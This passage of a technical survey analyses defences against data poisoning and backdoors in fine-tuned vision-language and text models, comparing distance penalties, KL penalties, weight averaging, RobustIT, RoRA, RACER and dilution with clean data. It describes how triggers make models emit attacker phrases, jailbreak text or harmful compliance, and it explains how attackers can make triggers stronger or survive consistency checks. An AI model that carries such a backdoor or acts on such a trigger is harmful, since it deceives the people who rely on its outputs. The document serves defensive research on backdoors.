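Under full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, which can make the model lose what it learned in pretraining. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a scene classifier on indoor scenes with weight decay, its accuracy on the original scenes fell from 54.7% to 30.6%. With L2-SP, which penalizes distance from the pretrained weights instead, it fell to 49.4%.

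Under LoRA, weight decay acts on the thin matrices A and B, while the base matrix stays frozen. If A and B shrink to zero, so does their product, and the model returns to the base model. According to *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025), a penalty of (k/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) has the same effect as the penalty

k(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σs are the singular values of the update BA. Their sum is the nuclear norm. *GPart* (2026) objects that weight decay on LoRA controls only an upper bound on the update's size. Both statements are correct, as a case with single numbers shows. If b = 4 and a = 0.25, their product is 1 but half the sum of their squares is 8.03. If both are 1, the product is still 1 and half the sum of squares is also 1. Weight decay favors the balanced pair, for which the bound is exact.

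At common settings, weight decay may do very little in a short training run. Many optimizers apply it by shrinking each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay strength of 0.01, this shrinks a weight by only about 0.2% over 1,000 steps.

A third method compares the models' outputs instead of their weights. Let p₀(x) and p(x) be the probabilities that the base model and the tuned model give to a possible next token x. The loss is then

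L = L_task + β Σ p₀(x) log(p₀(x)/p(x))

with the sum taken over all tokens and averaged over the positions in the answer. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Some methods swap the roles of p and p₀. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) lists KL penalties among the most straightforward defenses against harmful fine-tuning of text models.

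Finally, the trainer can fine-tune normally and then average the result w₁ with the base weights:

w_avg = (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, known as WiSE-FT, to keep fine-tuned CLIP models accurate on images unlike their training data. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to language models. Neither paper used poisoned data.

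### What a distance penalty does in one direction

Consider a single weight w that starts at zero in the base model. A share p of the training samples pulls it toward a value w*, and the other samples don't affect it. The curvature h measures how steeply the loss on those samples rises as w moves away from w*. With L2-SP, the loss is

L = p(h/2)(w − w*)² + (k/2)w²

At the minimum, the two pulls balance, so ph(w* − w) = kw. The weight therefore settles at

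w = w* × ph/(ph + k)

Li and colleagues derive the same kind of ratio for each independent direction of a network's weights, assuming the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. The table shows how much of w* remains at three penalty strengths.

| What the direction encodes | p | h | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common clean feature | 0.99 | 1 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| Rare, weak poison | 0.01 | 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
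| Rare, strong trigger | 0.01 | 100 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| Rare but legitimate skill | 0.01 | 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |

A moderate penalty nearly removes the weak poison and leaves most of the common feature, but it barely affects the strong trigger. A penalty large enough to halve the strong trigger also halves the common feature.

An attacker can raise h by making the trigger more prominent. Suppose the trigger adds a to one image feature, a weight w multiplies that feature, and the attacker wants an output of y. With a squared-error loss of ½(wa − y)², the curvature h is a², so a trigger that changes the feature ten times as much has 100 times the curvature. The weight also has to move only a tenth as far, because w* = y/a, and this smaller move incurs a smaller penalty.

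*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that backdoor success depends on the share of poisoned samples, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model as set by its training options. These factors correspond roughly to p, h and k. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyzes models trained on a series of tasks. It proves that, for some problems, no regularization-based method can guarantee that training converges if the poisoning is frequent and unlimited in size.

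The poisons that a penalty stops most easily may be the ones that would have failed without it, such as the 7-pixel patch in *ProjLens*.

Feature collisions are a more promising case. At a poison rate of 1.4%, which was enough for Xu and colleagues' dashboard-light attack, a poison with a curvature of 1 would keep 58% of its weight change under a penalty of k = 0.01. The base model may already describe check-engine lights correctly, so keeping the weights close to it would preserve that knowledge. But the real curvature is unknown, and the remaining weight change might still be enough for the attack.

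The calculation gives the value a weight settles at, not how often the attack succeeds. A model either writes the attacker's phrase or doesn't, so half the weight change could produce the phrase every time or never. The formula also assumes that training lasts long enough for the weight to settle.

### The cost to rare skills

The weak poison and the legitimate skill have identical rows in the table because the penalty depends only on how many samples support a change and how strongly they support it. If 1% of the training samples teach the model to read handwritten gas meters, which the base model can't read, the penalty will weaken this new skill as much as a poison with the same p and h.

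Keeping the weights close to the base model mainly hinders new skills that have few examples. It harms skills the base model already has much less, since they need little or no change. This is why L2-SP performed so well in Li and colleagues' test of the original scene task.

A benchmark average can easily hide this drawback. If questions about meters make up 1% of the test, losing the skill completely lowers the average by at most one percentage point. Trainers who use a distance penalty should therefore test their rare tasks separately.

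LoRA's form of weight decay makes the division sharper. A penalty of k|w| in the one-direction model subtracts a constant instead of taking a fraction:

w = w* − k/(ph), or zero if this is negative

With w* = 1 and k = 0.01, the common feature and the strong trigger each keep 99% of w*, while the weak poison and the rare skill drop to zero. This result applies to LoRA only if each of the four has its own singular direction, which won't be exactly true of real updates.

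*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) offers some indirect support for this kind of penalty. It applied a nuclear-norm penalty to the full weight matrices of image and text classifiers, which resisted wrong labels better than classifiers with a matched squared penalty. Scattered wrong labels resemble untargeted poisoning because they may pull the weights in many weak directions. However, the experiment provides little evidence about backdoors, and its penalty pulled the weights toward zero rather than toward a base model.

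### Tests on LLaVA's projector

L2-SP penalizes the total size of the update, measured as the squared distance from the base model. This equals the sum of the update's squared singular values. In Yang and colleagues' tests, these values were nearly the same for poisoned and clean updates, so L2-SP would penalize both by almost the same amount.

Removing the divergent directions stopped the backdoors, although these directions made up only 3.0% to 14.9% of the update's squared size across the six attacks. Gradually shrinking the whole update is therefore an inefficient way to remove a backdoor.

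The closest test is Yang and colleagues' evasion experiment with a visible patch, in which the attacker penalized the strongest singular values of the projector's update:

L = L_CE + λ(σ₁ + … + σₖ)

Here k is the number of directions the repair inspects, normally ten. The penalty resembles the one weight decay produces under LoRA, except that it excludes the weaker directions. The table shows the results before any repair.

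| λ | Largest singular value, second projector layer | ASR | Caption score (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.94 | 100% | 123.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.68 | 100% | 127.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 100% | 129.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 99.4% | 123.6 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 99.8% | 129.9 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 99.8% | 131.3 |

The model kept its backdoor at every penalty strength, and its captions didn't get worse. This fits the prediction for a strong trigger, since the patch was visible and Yang and colleagues' default poison rate was 10%. The result doesn't show whether a penalty would stop a fainter poison at a rate of 0.1% or 1%. It also doesn't show what happens when the update becomes much smaller, because the largest singular value stopped falling at λ = 0.5.

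Yang and colleagues' other penalty did stop the same kind of backdoor. It applied only outside the directions of clean training. In the one-direction model, this amounts to setting k to zero for the clean directions and raising it for the rest. The trainer can then suppress a strong trigger without weakening the common features. A rare skill would still be weakened if the trusted samples used to find the clean directions contained no examples of it.

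The abrupt change in that experiment also shows a limit of the one-direction model. If ph were 0.27, raising the penalty from 0.27 to 0.28 would, according to the formula, reduce the remaining share of w* only from 50% to 49%, yet the attack collapsed. Either the attack needs a minimum amount of the weight change to work, or chance differences between training runs had a large effect.

### Penalizing changed outputs

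A KL penalty treats rare data differently. Suppose that the training data always gives the token y for a certain kind of input, and the model can recognize that input well enough to fit its answer separately. Minimizing the loss gives y a probability of

p(y) = (1 + βp₀(y))/(1 + β)

The share of poisoned samples doesn't appear in the formula, because each sample contributes both the loss term that favors y and the penalty that opposes it. If the base model assigns the attacker's token a probability near zero, fine-tuning with a penalty of β = 0.1 still raises that probability to 91%. The attacker's token is the most probable one for any β up to 1.

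A stronger penalty starts to separate plausible answers from implausible ones. At β = 5, the attacker's token gets a probability of 17%, while a correct token that already had 60% under the base model gets 67%. A KL penalty could therefore protect a rare skill whose answers are already plausible under the base model, which a weight penalty can't do. However, it also makes correct answers harder to learn when they are new to the base model.

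The penalty's effect also depends on which inputs it covers. If the trainer computes it only on trusted pictures with no trigger, it does not oppose the attacker's phrase on triggered pictures. If it also covers the suspect data, it might help against feature collisions. The base model represents a poisoned low-fuel picture as a check-engine light, so a strong penalty would favor the check-engine description. Nobody seems to have tested this.

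The existing tests used text models. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied reinforcement learning with several participants, one of whom supplied poisoned answers. KL penalties with weights of 0.01 and 0.1 gave minimal protection and harmed learning when there was no attack. Reinforcement learning uses a different loss, but the weak protection is consistent with the calculation above for such small weights.

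*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tried stronger penalties while a Qwen text model learned from another model's outputs, to keep it from picking up a tendency to give malicious responses. The second score, in the last column, apparently measures how well the model learned its intended task.

| Method | Malicious-response score | Change in task score, points |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, strength 0.5 | 26.3 | −0.7 |
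| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.1 | −3.5 |
| KL penalty, strength 1.5 | 13.6 | −6.5 |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.9 | −8.8 |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.6 | −12.3 |
| Corridor regularization | 6.5 | 0.0 |

The KL penalty reduced malicious responses, but each reduction came with a greater loss of performance on the intended task. Corridor regularization penalizes movement only along a direction associated with the unwanted trait, and only outside a tolerated range. It achieved a similar reduction with no measured loss on the intended task, though its malicious-response score varied by about 5 points between runs. Like Yang and colleagues' directional penalty, it depends on first finding the right direction, which a trainer facing an unknown poison may not be able to do.

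*Learning to Stay Safe* also describes LISA, a method for text models that alternates between training on safety data and on the user's data, while limiting how far the weights move between the two phases. LISA reduced harmful outputs with little loss of performance. Because it also trains on safety data, the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from limiting the weight changes.

### Averaging with the base weights

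WiSE-FT averages the base and fine-tuned weights, which multiplies the whole weight update by α. At α = 0.5, a common feature, a strong trigger and a rare skill all keep half of their weight change. Averaging can therefore protect the model only if, as α decreases, the backdoor fails before the ordinary task does.

In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a cleanly tuned CLIP classifier from those of a backdoored one and called the difference the backdoor vector. As they added more of this vector to the clean model, attack success rose sharply while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

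They also averaged one backdoored model with nine cleanly tuned models, which reduced the backdoor vector to a tenth of its size. An ordinary patch backdoor then worked 0.2% of the time on CIFAR100 and 0.3% on ImageNet100, two image classification tasks. Clean accuracy was 89.7% and 85.9%, the same as with ten clean models. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) had proposed the same approach for text models, using models from public hubs to dilute the backdoor.

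The nine other models had all learned the task, so averaging with them preserved it. But WiSE-FT averages with the base model alone, so using it to reduce a backdoor to a tenth would also reduce everything the model had learned from clean data to a tenth.

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used the base weights to repair backdoored BERT text classifiers. It reset a random selection of weights to their base values and then trained the model on a small clean set. If α is the share of tuned weights kept, each weight's expected value after the reset is the same as under WiSE-FT. The method also reset the embeddings of 200 suspicious words.

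| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 16.6% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| IMDB | 100% | 17.9% | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 12.0% | 95.5% | 93.6% |

These are averages over seven attacks. Clean training without the resets left the average success rate at 100% after rounding, so the resets were essential, but the comparison doesn't show how much the random resets and the embedding repair each contributed. Part of the remaining 12% to 18% is probably ordinary error, because these classifiers also mislabel some reviews that contain no trigger. However, one attack on IMDB still succeeded 66.2% of the time.

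Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the weights that had changed most instead of a random selection. Average attack success rates were higher, at 23% to 25%, so the size of a weight's change was evidently not a useful guide to whether to keep it.

The closest equivalent in a vision-language model is a control experiment by Liu and colleagues that reset random projector channels. The resets weakened every attack, though less on Qwen3-VL than on LLaVA, and no caption score fell by more than 0.9 points. This suggests that averaging might also weaken a projector backdoor before it lowers caption quality.

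A direct test would take little compute because WiSE-FT needs no retraining. Researchers could average the weights of an already poisoned LLaVA with those of its base model, then measure attack success, caption quality and performance on rare skills at several values of α.

Even a successful test would apply only to triggers that the base model ignores. Pawlak and colleagues also tested BadMerging, an attack that optimizes its trigger to exploit weaknesses already in the base model. After they averaged the poisoned model with the nine clean models, the attack still worked 27.3% of the time on CIFAR100 and 84.0% on ImageNet100. Its trigger can mislead the base model without training on poisoned data, so moving the weights closer to the base model can't remove those weaknesses.

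L2-SP, a KL penalty, WiSE-FT and weight decay under LoRA would likewise tend to preserve a backdoor that was already in the base model.

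## Regularizing how the trained part responds to inputs

A distance penalty limits how far the weights move, regardless of how the movement affects the model's behavior. But Yang and colleagues found that training LLaVA's projector on clean and poisoned data can move its weights equally far. A trainer can instead penalize how the model responds to its inputs. A backdoor is a kind of shortcut, since one pattern determines the answer whatever else the picture shows. Signs of a shortcut might include unusually strong activations or a response that changes sharply when the pattern changes slightly.

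In published tests, some penalties of this kind nearly eliminated trigger backdoors. There is little reason to expect them to stop feature collisions, which have no trigger. They could also make a model ignore rare details that matter. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

### RobustIT's two constraints

*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustIT, a method for an honest trainer whose data may be poisoned. The trainer doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's chosen output or which samples are poisoned. The vision encoder and the core of the language model stay frozen. Training updates only the word-embedding layer, the output layer and the network connecting the two models, which serves as the projector.

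The first constraint is a consistency loss. For each picture x, RobustIT makes a copy x̃ with slightly different colors or with left and right reversed. For each text t, it makes a copy t̃ by dropping random tokens or substituting synonyms. The full loss is

L = L_task + α(‖H(x) − H(x̃)‖² + ‖E(t) − E(t̃)‖²)

where H is the projector's output and E is the text embedding. Xun and colleagues reason that a trigger works only if it looks almost exactly as it did in training, while the meaning of an ordinary picture survives small changes. Penalizing the difference between the copies should therefore weaken the response to the trigger and leave ordinary responses alone.

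The second constraint, which Xun and colleagues call anomalous activation regularization, is a mask and adds nothing to the loss. Each image feature is a list of numbers, or channels. For every batch, RobustIT gives channel d the score

b_d = −(average of |X_d|)

where X_d is the channel's value. It then updates a running score, g ← βg + (1 − β)b. It keeps the share γ of channels with the highest running scores, which are the least active ones, and sets the others to zero. The preferred settings are γ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, so half the channels go. This is meant to suppress channels that respond abnormally strongly to a trigger.

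### What the constraints should suppress

The one-weight model from the discussion of distance penalties also shows what the consistency loss does. With the same trigger of size a, weight w and target output y, suppose that a share q of the trigger survives in the altered copy. The loss on a poisoned sample is then

½(wa − y)² + α(wa − wqa)²

and its minimum is at

w = w*/(1 + 2α(1 − q)²)

where w* is again y/a, the weight reached without a penalty. With α = 2, the results are as follows.

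| Share of the trigger that survives alteration | Share of w* that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

The formula doesn't include the poison rate or the trigger's strength, so an attacker gains nothing here by making the trigger more prominent, a tactic that defeats a distance penalty. But the loss has no effect on a trigger that survives the alterations. For example, flipping an image moves a corner patch to the opposite corner without removing it, so the projector can satisfy the loss by reacting to the patch in both places.

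A more basic problem with the mask is that it ranks channels by their average activity. Suppose one channel has an activity of 1 in every picture, while another has 0.1 in ordinary pictures and 10 in triggered ones. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, the averages are 1 and about 0.2, so the mask removes the ordinary channel first. The second channel's response to the trigger would have to exceed 90 for the mask to rank it above the first.

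### RobustIT's results

Xun and colleagues tested RobustIT on a version of Otter, an open vision-language model, whose language model has about one billion parameters. They poisoned 1% of the training data with each of seven attacks. The table shows the results for Flickr30k captions, with clean performance measured by CIDEr.

| Attack | ASR, ordinary tuning | ASR, RobustIT | CIDEr, ordinary tuning | CIDEr, RobustIT |
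|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| BadNets (patch) | 13.9% | 0.0% | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 26.7% | 0.0% | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Blended | 90.6% | 0.8% | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| SSBA (invisible, specific to each image) | 84.8% | 0.0% | 20.2 | 35.4 |
| FTrojan (subtle pattern) | 60.9% | 0.1% | 34.8 | 39.4 |
| TrojVQA (picture and text) | 99.0% | 0.1% | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| VLTrojan (picture and text) | 97.2% | 3.4% | 38.9 | 41.3 |

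On COCO, RobustIT lowered attack success rates from between 15.6% and 99.1% to about 1%, the same rate as after clean training. The whole method added 14% to training time.

These are strong results, although the patch and wave attacks were weak to begin with. The caption scores are harder to interpret. RobustIT scored 54.1 after clean training but at most 41.3 after poisoned training, whereas under ordinary tuning six of the seven attacks barely changed the scores. Either the poison removes most of RobustIT's benefit to captions, or something else differed between the runs.

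Xun and colleagues also tested each constraint alone, against VLTrojan on COCO.

| Method | ASR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 81.9% | 69.2 |
| Mask only | 8.0% | 74.8 |
| Consistency loss only | 3.3% | 67.1 |
| Both | 0.6% | 74.4 |

The undefended attack succeeded 99.1% of the time in the main COCO results, so these figures apparently come from a different setup. In the table, each constraint worked well alone, and the mask seems to have offset the small reduction in caption quality caused by the consistency loss.

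The mask probably did not work by finding abnormal activations. Its scores in this table almost exactly match those for β = 1 in a separate test of β. At β = 1, the formula never updates the running score, so activity during training does not affect which channels the mask removes. The preferred value, β = 0.9, did only slightly better, with an attack success rate of 7.0%. Removing any large set of channels may be enough, much as resetting random projector channels weakened the backdoors in Liu and colleagues' control experiment. Testing a randomly chosen mask would be a simple way to check.

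The consistency loss needs a similar control. Training on the altered pictures with only the ordinary loss would show whether the benefit comes from the consistency loss or just from more varied data.

### A similar method with weaker results

The closest thing to an independent check is *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* by Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who cite RobustIT but didn't run it. Like RobustIT, their method makes a second copy of each image and uses a loss term to keep the two copies' features similar. It makes the second copy by covering, scrambling or replacing a random area of 1% to 5% of the image. A second loss term penalizes the model for giving the two copies similar output probabilities, and a third discourages overconfident outputs.

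Fang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data for OpenFlamingo, another open model. Against a patch trigger, the feature term alone reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 65.6%, adding the second term reduced it to 53.7%, and using all three terms reduced it to 48.7%. With the full method, attack success rates were still 27% to 59% across six attacks on OpenFlamingo and 33% to 60% on Otter. Without any attack, the method lowered OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score from 98.9 to 89.4.

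This doesn't refute RobustIT, because Fang and colleagues used five times the poison rate and altered a small part of each picture, while RobustIT changes the colors of the whole picture or reverses it. But the gap between the results is a reason for caution, since a feature-consistency loss on its own left two-thirds of the attacks working in Fang and colleagues' study and about 3% in RobustIT's.

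The two methods also rest on opposite assumptions. Xun and colleagues expect a backdoor's response to break down when the picture changes, while Fang and colleagues expect it to stay suspiciously constant. Both can be right, depending on whether the change affects the trigger. A small patch placed at random usually misses a trigger in the corner, so the model writes the attacker's phrase for both copies. But a correct answer should also stay the same when an irrelevant part of the picture changes, so the second term penalizes good answers too, which may explain some of the loss in caption quality.

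### RoRA and backdoors already in the base model

Luong and Chen propose RoRA for a different task, removing a backdoor that is already in the base model's weights by fine-tuning on clean data. They tested it only on text classifiers, so their results don't show whether it would help a vision-language model resist new poison. They argue that plain LoRA fails to remove such backdoors because its updates are too small and point in unhelpful directions. RoRA changes LoRA in three ways.

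During training, it randomly drops a share p of the base weights, usually 10%:

W′ = Dropout_p(W) + sBA

The adapter can then rely less on the base model and has to learn more of the task itself.

RoRA also adds the penalty

λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions in the singular value decomposition of W. This should keep the adapter away from directions that the base model already uses, which may include the trigger's. It can do so only if U and V contain just some of the directions, such as the strongest. If W is a square matrix of full rank and U and V contain all its directions, the penalty becomes λ(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²). That is ordinary weight decay on the adapter, which favors no direction over another.

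After training, RoRA enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the base weights:

s = σ_pre/σ_Δ

In the earlier example, where σ_pre was 20 and σ_Δ was 1, this gives a scale of 20, half of the 40 needed to guarantee that the backdoor fails. For that scale to be sufficient, the first two changes would have to more than double ρ_eff, which measures how strongly the update favors the correct label.

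The table shows attack success rates after RoRA as ranges across BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, except for the last cell, which covers only BERT and RoBERTa.

| Clean fine-tuning task | Rare-word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.3–7.5% | 10.5–17.1% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 2.7–7.3% | 1.5–10.2% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 4.9–30.2% | 60.1–74.9% |

Plain LoRA left at least 84% in every case, and RoRA's clean accuracy was at most three points lower in these tests. The weak results are for the grammar task, where full fine-tuning also failed.

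Separate tests on film reviews show which of the changes matter.

| Model and trigger | Plain LoRA | Dropout only | Direction penalty only | Full RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, rare word | 99.7% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1% | 65.7% | 93.8% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 100% | 23.0% | 77.5% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 12.8% | 98.4% | 11.9% |

Dropout provided most of the protection in three of the four cases, while the direction penalty alone gave almost none against the sentence trigger. But the protection depends on the dropout rate. On LLaMA, with 5% dropout instead of 10%, the rare-word trigger still worked 54.1% of the time, and a defender with no triggered examples would not notice the failure. Luong and Chen report RoRA's best result from several runs, so its typical benefit is probably smaller.

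They also added RoRA to three variants of LoRA. It often helped, but on LLaMA with product reviews, the sentence trigger still worked 94.4% of the time with the PiSSA variant and 89.2% with the DoRA variant.

RoRA would probably be a poor choice for someone fine-tuning a sound base model on suspect data. It drops base weights, which makes the adapter learn more from the training data, and it enlarges the update, which amplifies whatever the adapter has learned. If the data contains a backdoor, both changes could strengthen it.

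### Repairing vision-language models by smoothing their responses

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, take on RoRA's task in vision-language models, again by penalizing a sign of shortcut behavior. They measure how sharply a token's internal representation h changes direction from layer l to the next:

I = 1 − cos(h_l, h_{l+1})

In the backdoored models examined, a trigger made these changes larger in the deep layers. Image triggers mainly affected image tokens, and text triggers mainly affected text tokens.

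Their repair method, RACER, uses 100 clean samples. At each step, it first finds a small disturbance δ to the model's input embeddings that makes the changes of direction as large as possible. It then trains the model to keep them small despite the disturbance:

minimize L_task + α max I(δ)

The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger. RACER averages I separately over image and text tokens because a joint average would mostly reflect the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens and typically only a few dozen text tokens.

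Wei and colleagues planted 36 backdoors in LLaVA-1.5 and two Qwen models, poisoning 15% of the data. RACER reduced the average attack success rate from 98.6% to 1.1%, and the rate fell to zero in 32 cases. The highest remaining rate was 20.4%, for a blended trigger on LLaVA.

These results depend on weighting text tokens three or four times as heavily as image tokens. With equal weights, the refusal backdoors still worked 49% to 84% of the time on average, depending on the model. Wei and colleagues chose the weight for each model by balancing attack success against clean performance, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor could not do. But one setting per model worked for nearly all 12 of its backdoors, so someone repairing the same model could reuse it.

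Wei and colleagues also applied RACER to clean models, where it lowered VQAv2 accuracy by about 2.5 points. The resulting models scored 3.0 to 4.8 points lower on VQAv2 and 1.5 to 11.9 points lower on CIDEr than models given ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean samples. This second comparison better isolates how much the penalty lowers performance, because the extra clean training by itself improved all these scores.

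### Poison without a fixed pattern

Some tests used triggers that differ from picture to picture. RobustIT stopped SSBA, whose triggers are invisible, and the method of Fang and colleagues reduced the success rate of a similar attack, InputAware, from 98.1% to 27.1%. Fang and colleagues describe InputAware as one of the harder attacks to suppress, but it has the lowest remaining rate in their results. Both attacks add a trigger to each picture, and each uses a single network to generate all its patterns, so the patterns may have features in common.

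Feature collisions, such as the low-fuel picture with check-engine features, are a harder case. RobustIT's consistency loss could act on that picture in two ways:

- If the altered copy still has check-engine features, the projector gives nearly the same output for both copies, and the penalty is close to zero.
- If the alteration destroys the attacker's noise, the copy has low-fuel features. The penalty then pulls the projector's outputs for the two lights together, which could make the model more likely to confuse them.

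The Shadowcast poison survived random resizing and cropping, so the first outcome may be more common. Neither outcome would protect the model. The mask is also unlikely to help, because check-engine features are ordinary features and need not cause unusual activations. RACER might have the same difficulty, since the finished model misreads normal photographs without a trigger.

ImgTrojan would also be a useful test of the consistency loss. A photograph of a lighthouse is still recognizable after a small change in color, so the loss might leave the link between the photograph and the jailbreak text intact.

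### Rare details that should change the answer

A warning light is a small, bright detail that appears in few pictures and should change the model's answer completely. A patch trigger fits the same description. Under the one-weight formula, if an alteration removes the cue, only 20% of the learned response remains at α = 2, whether the cue is a trigger or a real light.

The alterations that RobustIT uses could easily affect useful details. On many dashboards an amber light means caution and a red one means stop, so penalizing responses to color could make the model worse at telling them apart. Flipping the image horizontally turns a left arrow into a right arrow. A trainer could choose alterations that preserve these details, but those alterations would also preserve a trigger that resembles a small amber light.

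Average caption scores on COCO or Flickr30k would probably not reveal this damage. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on a few hundred labeled warning lights, with and without the penalty, and score it on new photographs of each light.

The tests of RobustIT also did not include attacks designed to defeat it. The seven attacks came from earlier work, and Luong and Chen leave newer adaptive methods to future work. An attacker who knew which alterations RobustIT used could look for a trigger that survives them. In the one-weight model, such a trigger avoids the consistency loss entirely.

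## Diluting poisoned data with clean data

Freezing, low-rank adapters and regularization restrict how a model learns from its training data. A trainer can also leave the training method unchanged and add clean samples. One might expect this to help, because 50 poisoned samples make up 1.4% of a training set with 3,500 clean samples but only 0.05% of one with 100,000.

How much clean data helps depends on what it contains and when the model sees it. Unrelated clean data, such as ordinary captioned photographs, does not contradict the poison and may give almost no protection in a single pass through the data. Correctly labeled examples of the attacked concept, such as photographs of check-engine lights, should help in much smaller numbers because they do contradict it. Later fine-tuning on clean data removed ordinary trigger backdoors almost completely in one study but barely weakened most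 of them in another.

### Why the poison count can matter more than the poison rate

The one-direction model used earlier for distance penalties gives the value at which a weight settles after long training. Fine-tuning often makes only one pass through the data, so the weight may not have time to settle. Suppose again that the weight w starts at zero, that each poisoned sample pulls it toward w* with curvature h, and that clean samples don't affect it. The trainer uses batches of B samples and a learning rate of a. Because the loss is an average over the batch, a batch with one poisoned sample moves the weight by

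(ah/B)(w* − w)

Each poisoned sample therefore closes a fraction ah/B of the remaining distance to w*. After m poisoned samples, the model has learned the following share of w*:

1 − (1 − ah/B)^m ≈ 1 − exp(−ahm/B)

The formula doesn't include the number of clean samples. Adding clean data lowers the poison rate but lengthens the pass, and the model still trains on every poisoned sample once. If ah/B is 0.05, five poisoned samples give a learned share of about 22% and 50 give about 92%, whether the training set has a thousand clean samples or a million. If the trainer makes several passes, each repetition of a poisoned sample counts toward m.

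The poison rate does matter if the trainer fixes the number of steps. In T steps, the model trains on TB samples. At a poison rate of p, about TBp of these are poisoned, so the learned share is about 1 − exp(−ahTp). The table compares the two cases for 50 poisoned samples, batches of 32 and the same value of ah/B.

| Size of training set | Poison rate | Learned share after one full pass | Learned share after 100 steps |
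|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1.6% | 92% | 92% |
| 32,000 | 0.16% | 92% | 22% |
| 320,000 | 0.016% | 92% | 2% |

A run of 100 steps uses only 3,200 samples, however many are available. A trainer who adds 28,800 trusted samples to 3,200 suspect ones and still stops after 100 steps in effect replaces nine-tenths of the suspect samples with trusted ones. This protects the model, but also keeps it from learning most of what the suspect data would have taught it.

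A distance penalty also makes the poisoning rate matter, because it pulls the weight back at every step, including steps without poison, and more clean data adds more of those steps.

Clean pictures might also contain a little of the trigger's direction, as in the rank-one example of a poisoned projector. A clean picture that contains an amount e of that direction pulls the weight toward zero with a curvature of e²h. With e = 0.01, 100,000 clean pictures pull as hard as ten samples that directly contradict the poison. With e = 0.1, only 1,000 are needed. Dilution could therefore have some effect in a single pass, but only if the overlap is fairly large or the clean dataset is enormous.

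The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the exact numbers would differ. As with the distance penalty, the learned share is not an attack success rate.

### Tests with a fixed number of poisoned samples

The closest test of this prediction comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests. They included poisoned samples to train it to comply when a trigger phrase followed the request. They varied the amount of harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32, with a constant learning rate.

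Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and increasing clean data a hundredfold made very little difference. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a similar-looking phrase. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, so it doesn't depend on one model or training program.

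They also trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Here the poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

This second result is better known than the first but is weaker evidence about dilution. The larger models trained on more clean data, but they may also learn more from each example, and the two effects could cancel. Souly and colleagues partly separated these effects by training the two smallest models on half, one and two times the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well at all three amounts, though they span only a fourfold range.

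In a third set of experiments, they continued training Pythia, an open text model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data poisoned to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates. The amount of clean text that Pythia had seen before the poisoning also made no visible difference to attack success.

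The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Plain gradient descent would not produce this effect in the one-direction model, but Adam might, because it limits how far one update can move a weight, regardless of how many poisoned samples the batch contains. An attacker who adds a few samples to a large dataset would rarely run into this limit, since most batches would contain at most one poisoned sample.

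Nobody seems to have repeated the fine-tuning test on a vision-language model. Papers in this field usually report a poison rate, and in a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples rises with the rate. The jump in *BackdoorVLM* between poison rates of 1% and 5% could be due to either. A direct test would take the 50 or so pairs that were enough for Shadowcast among 3,500 clean images and mix them into 100,000 clean images, again with a single pass.

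### ImgTrojan with one poisoned photograph

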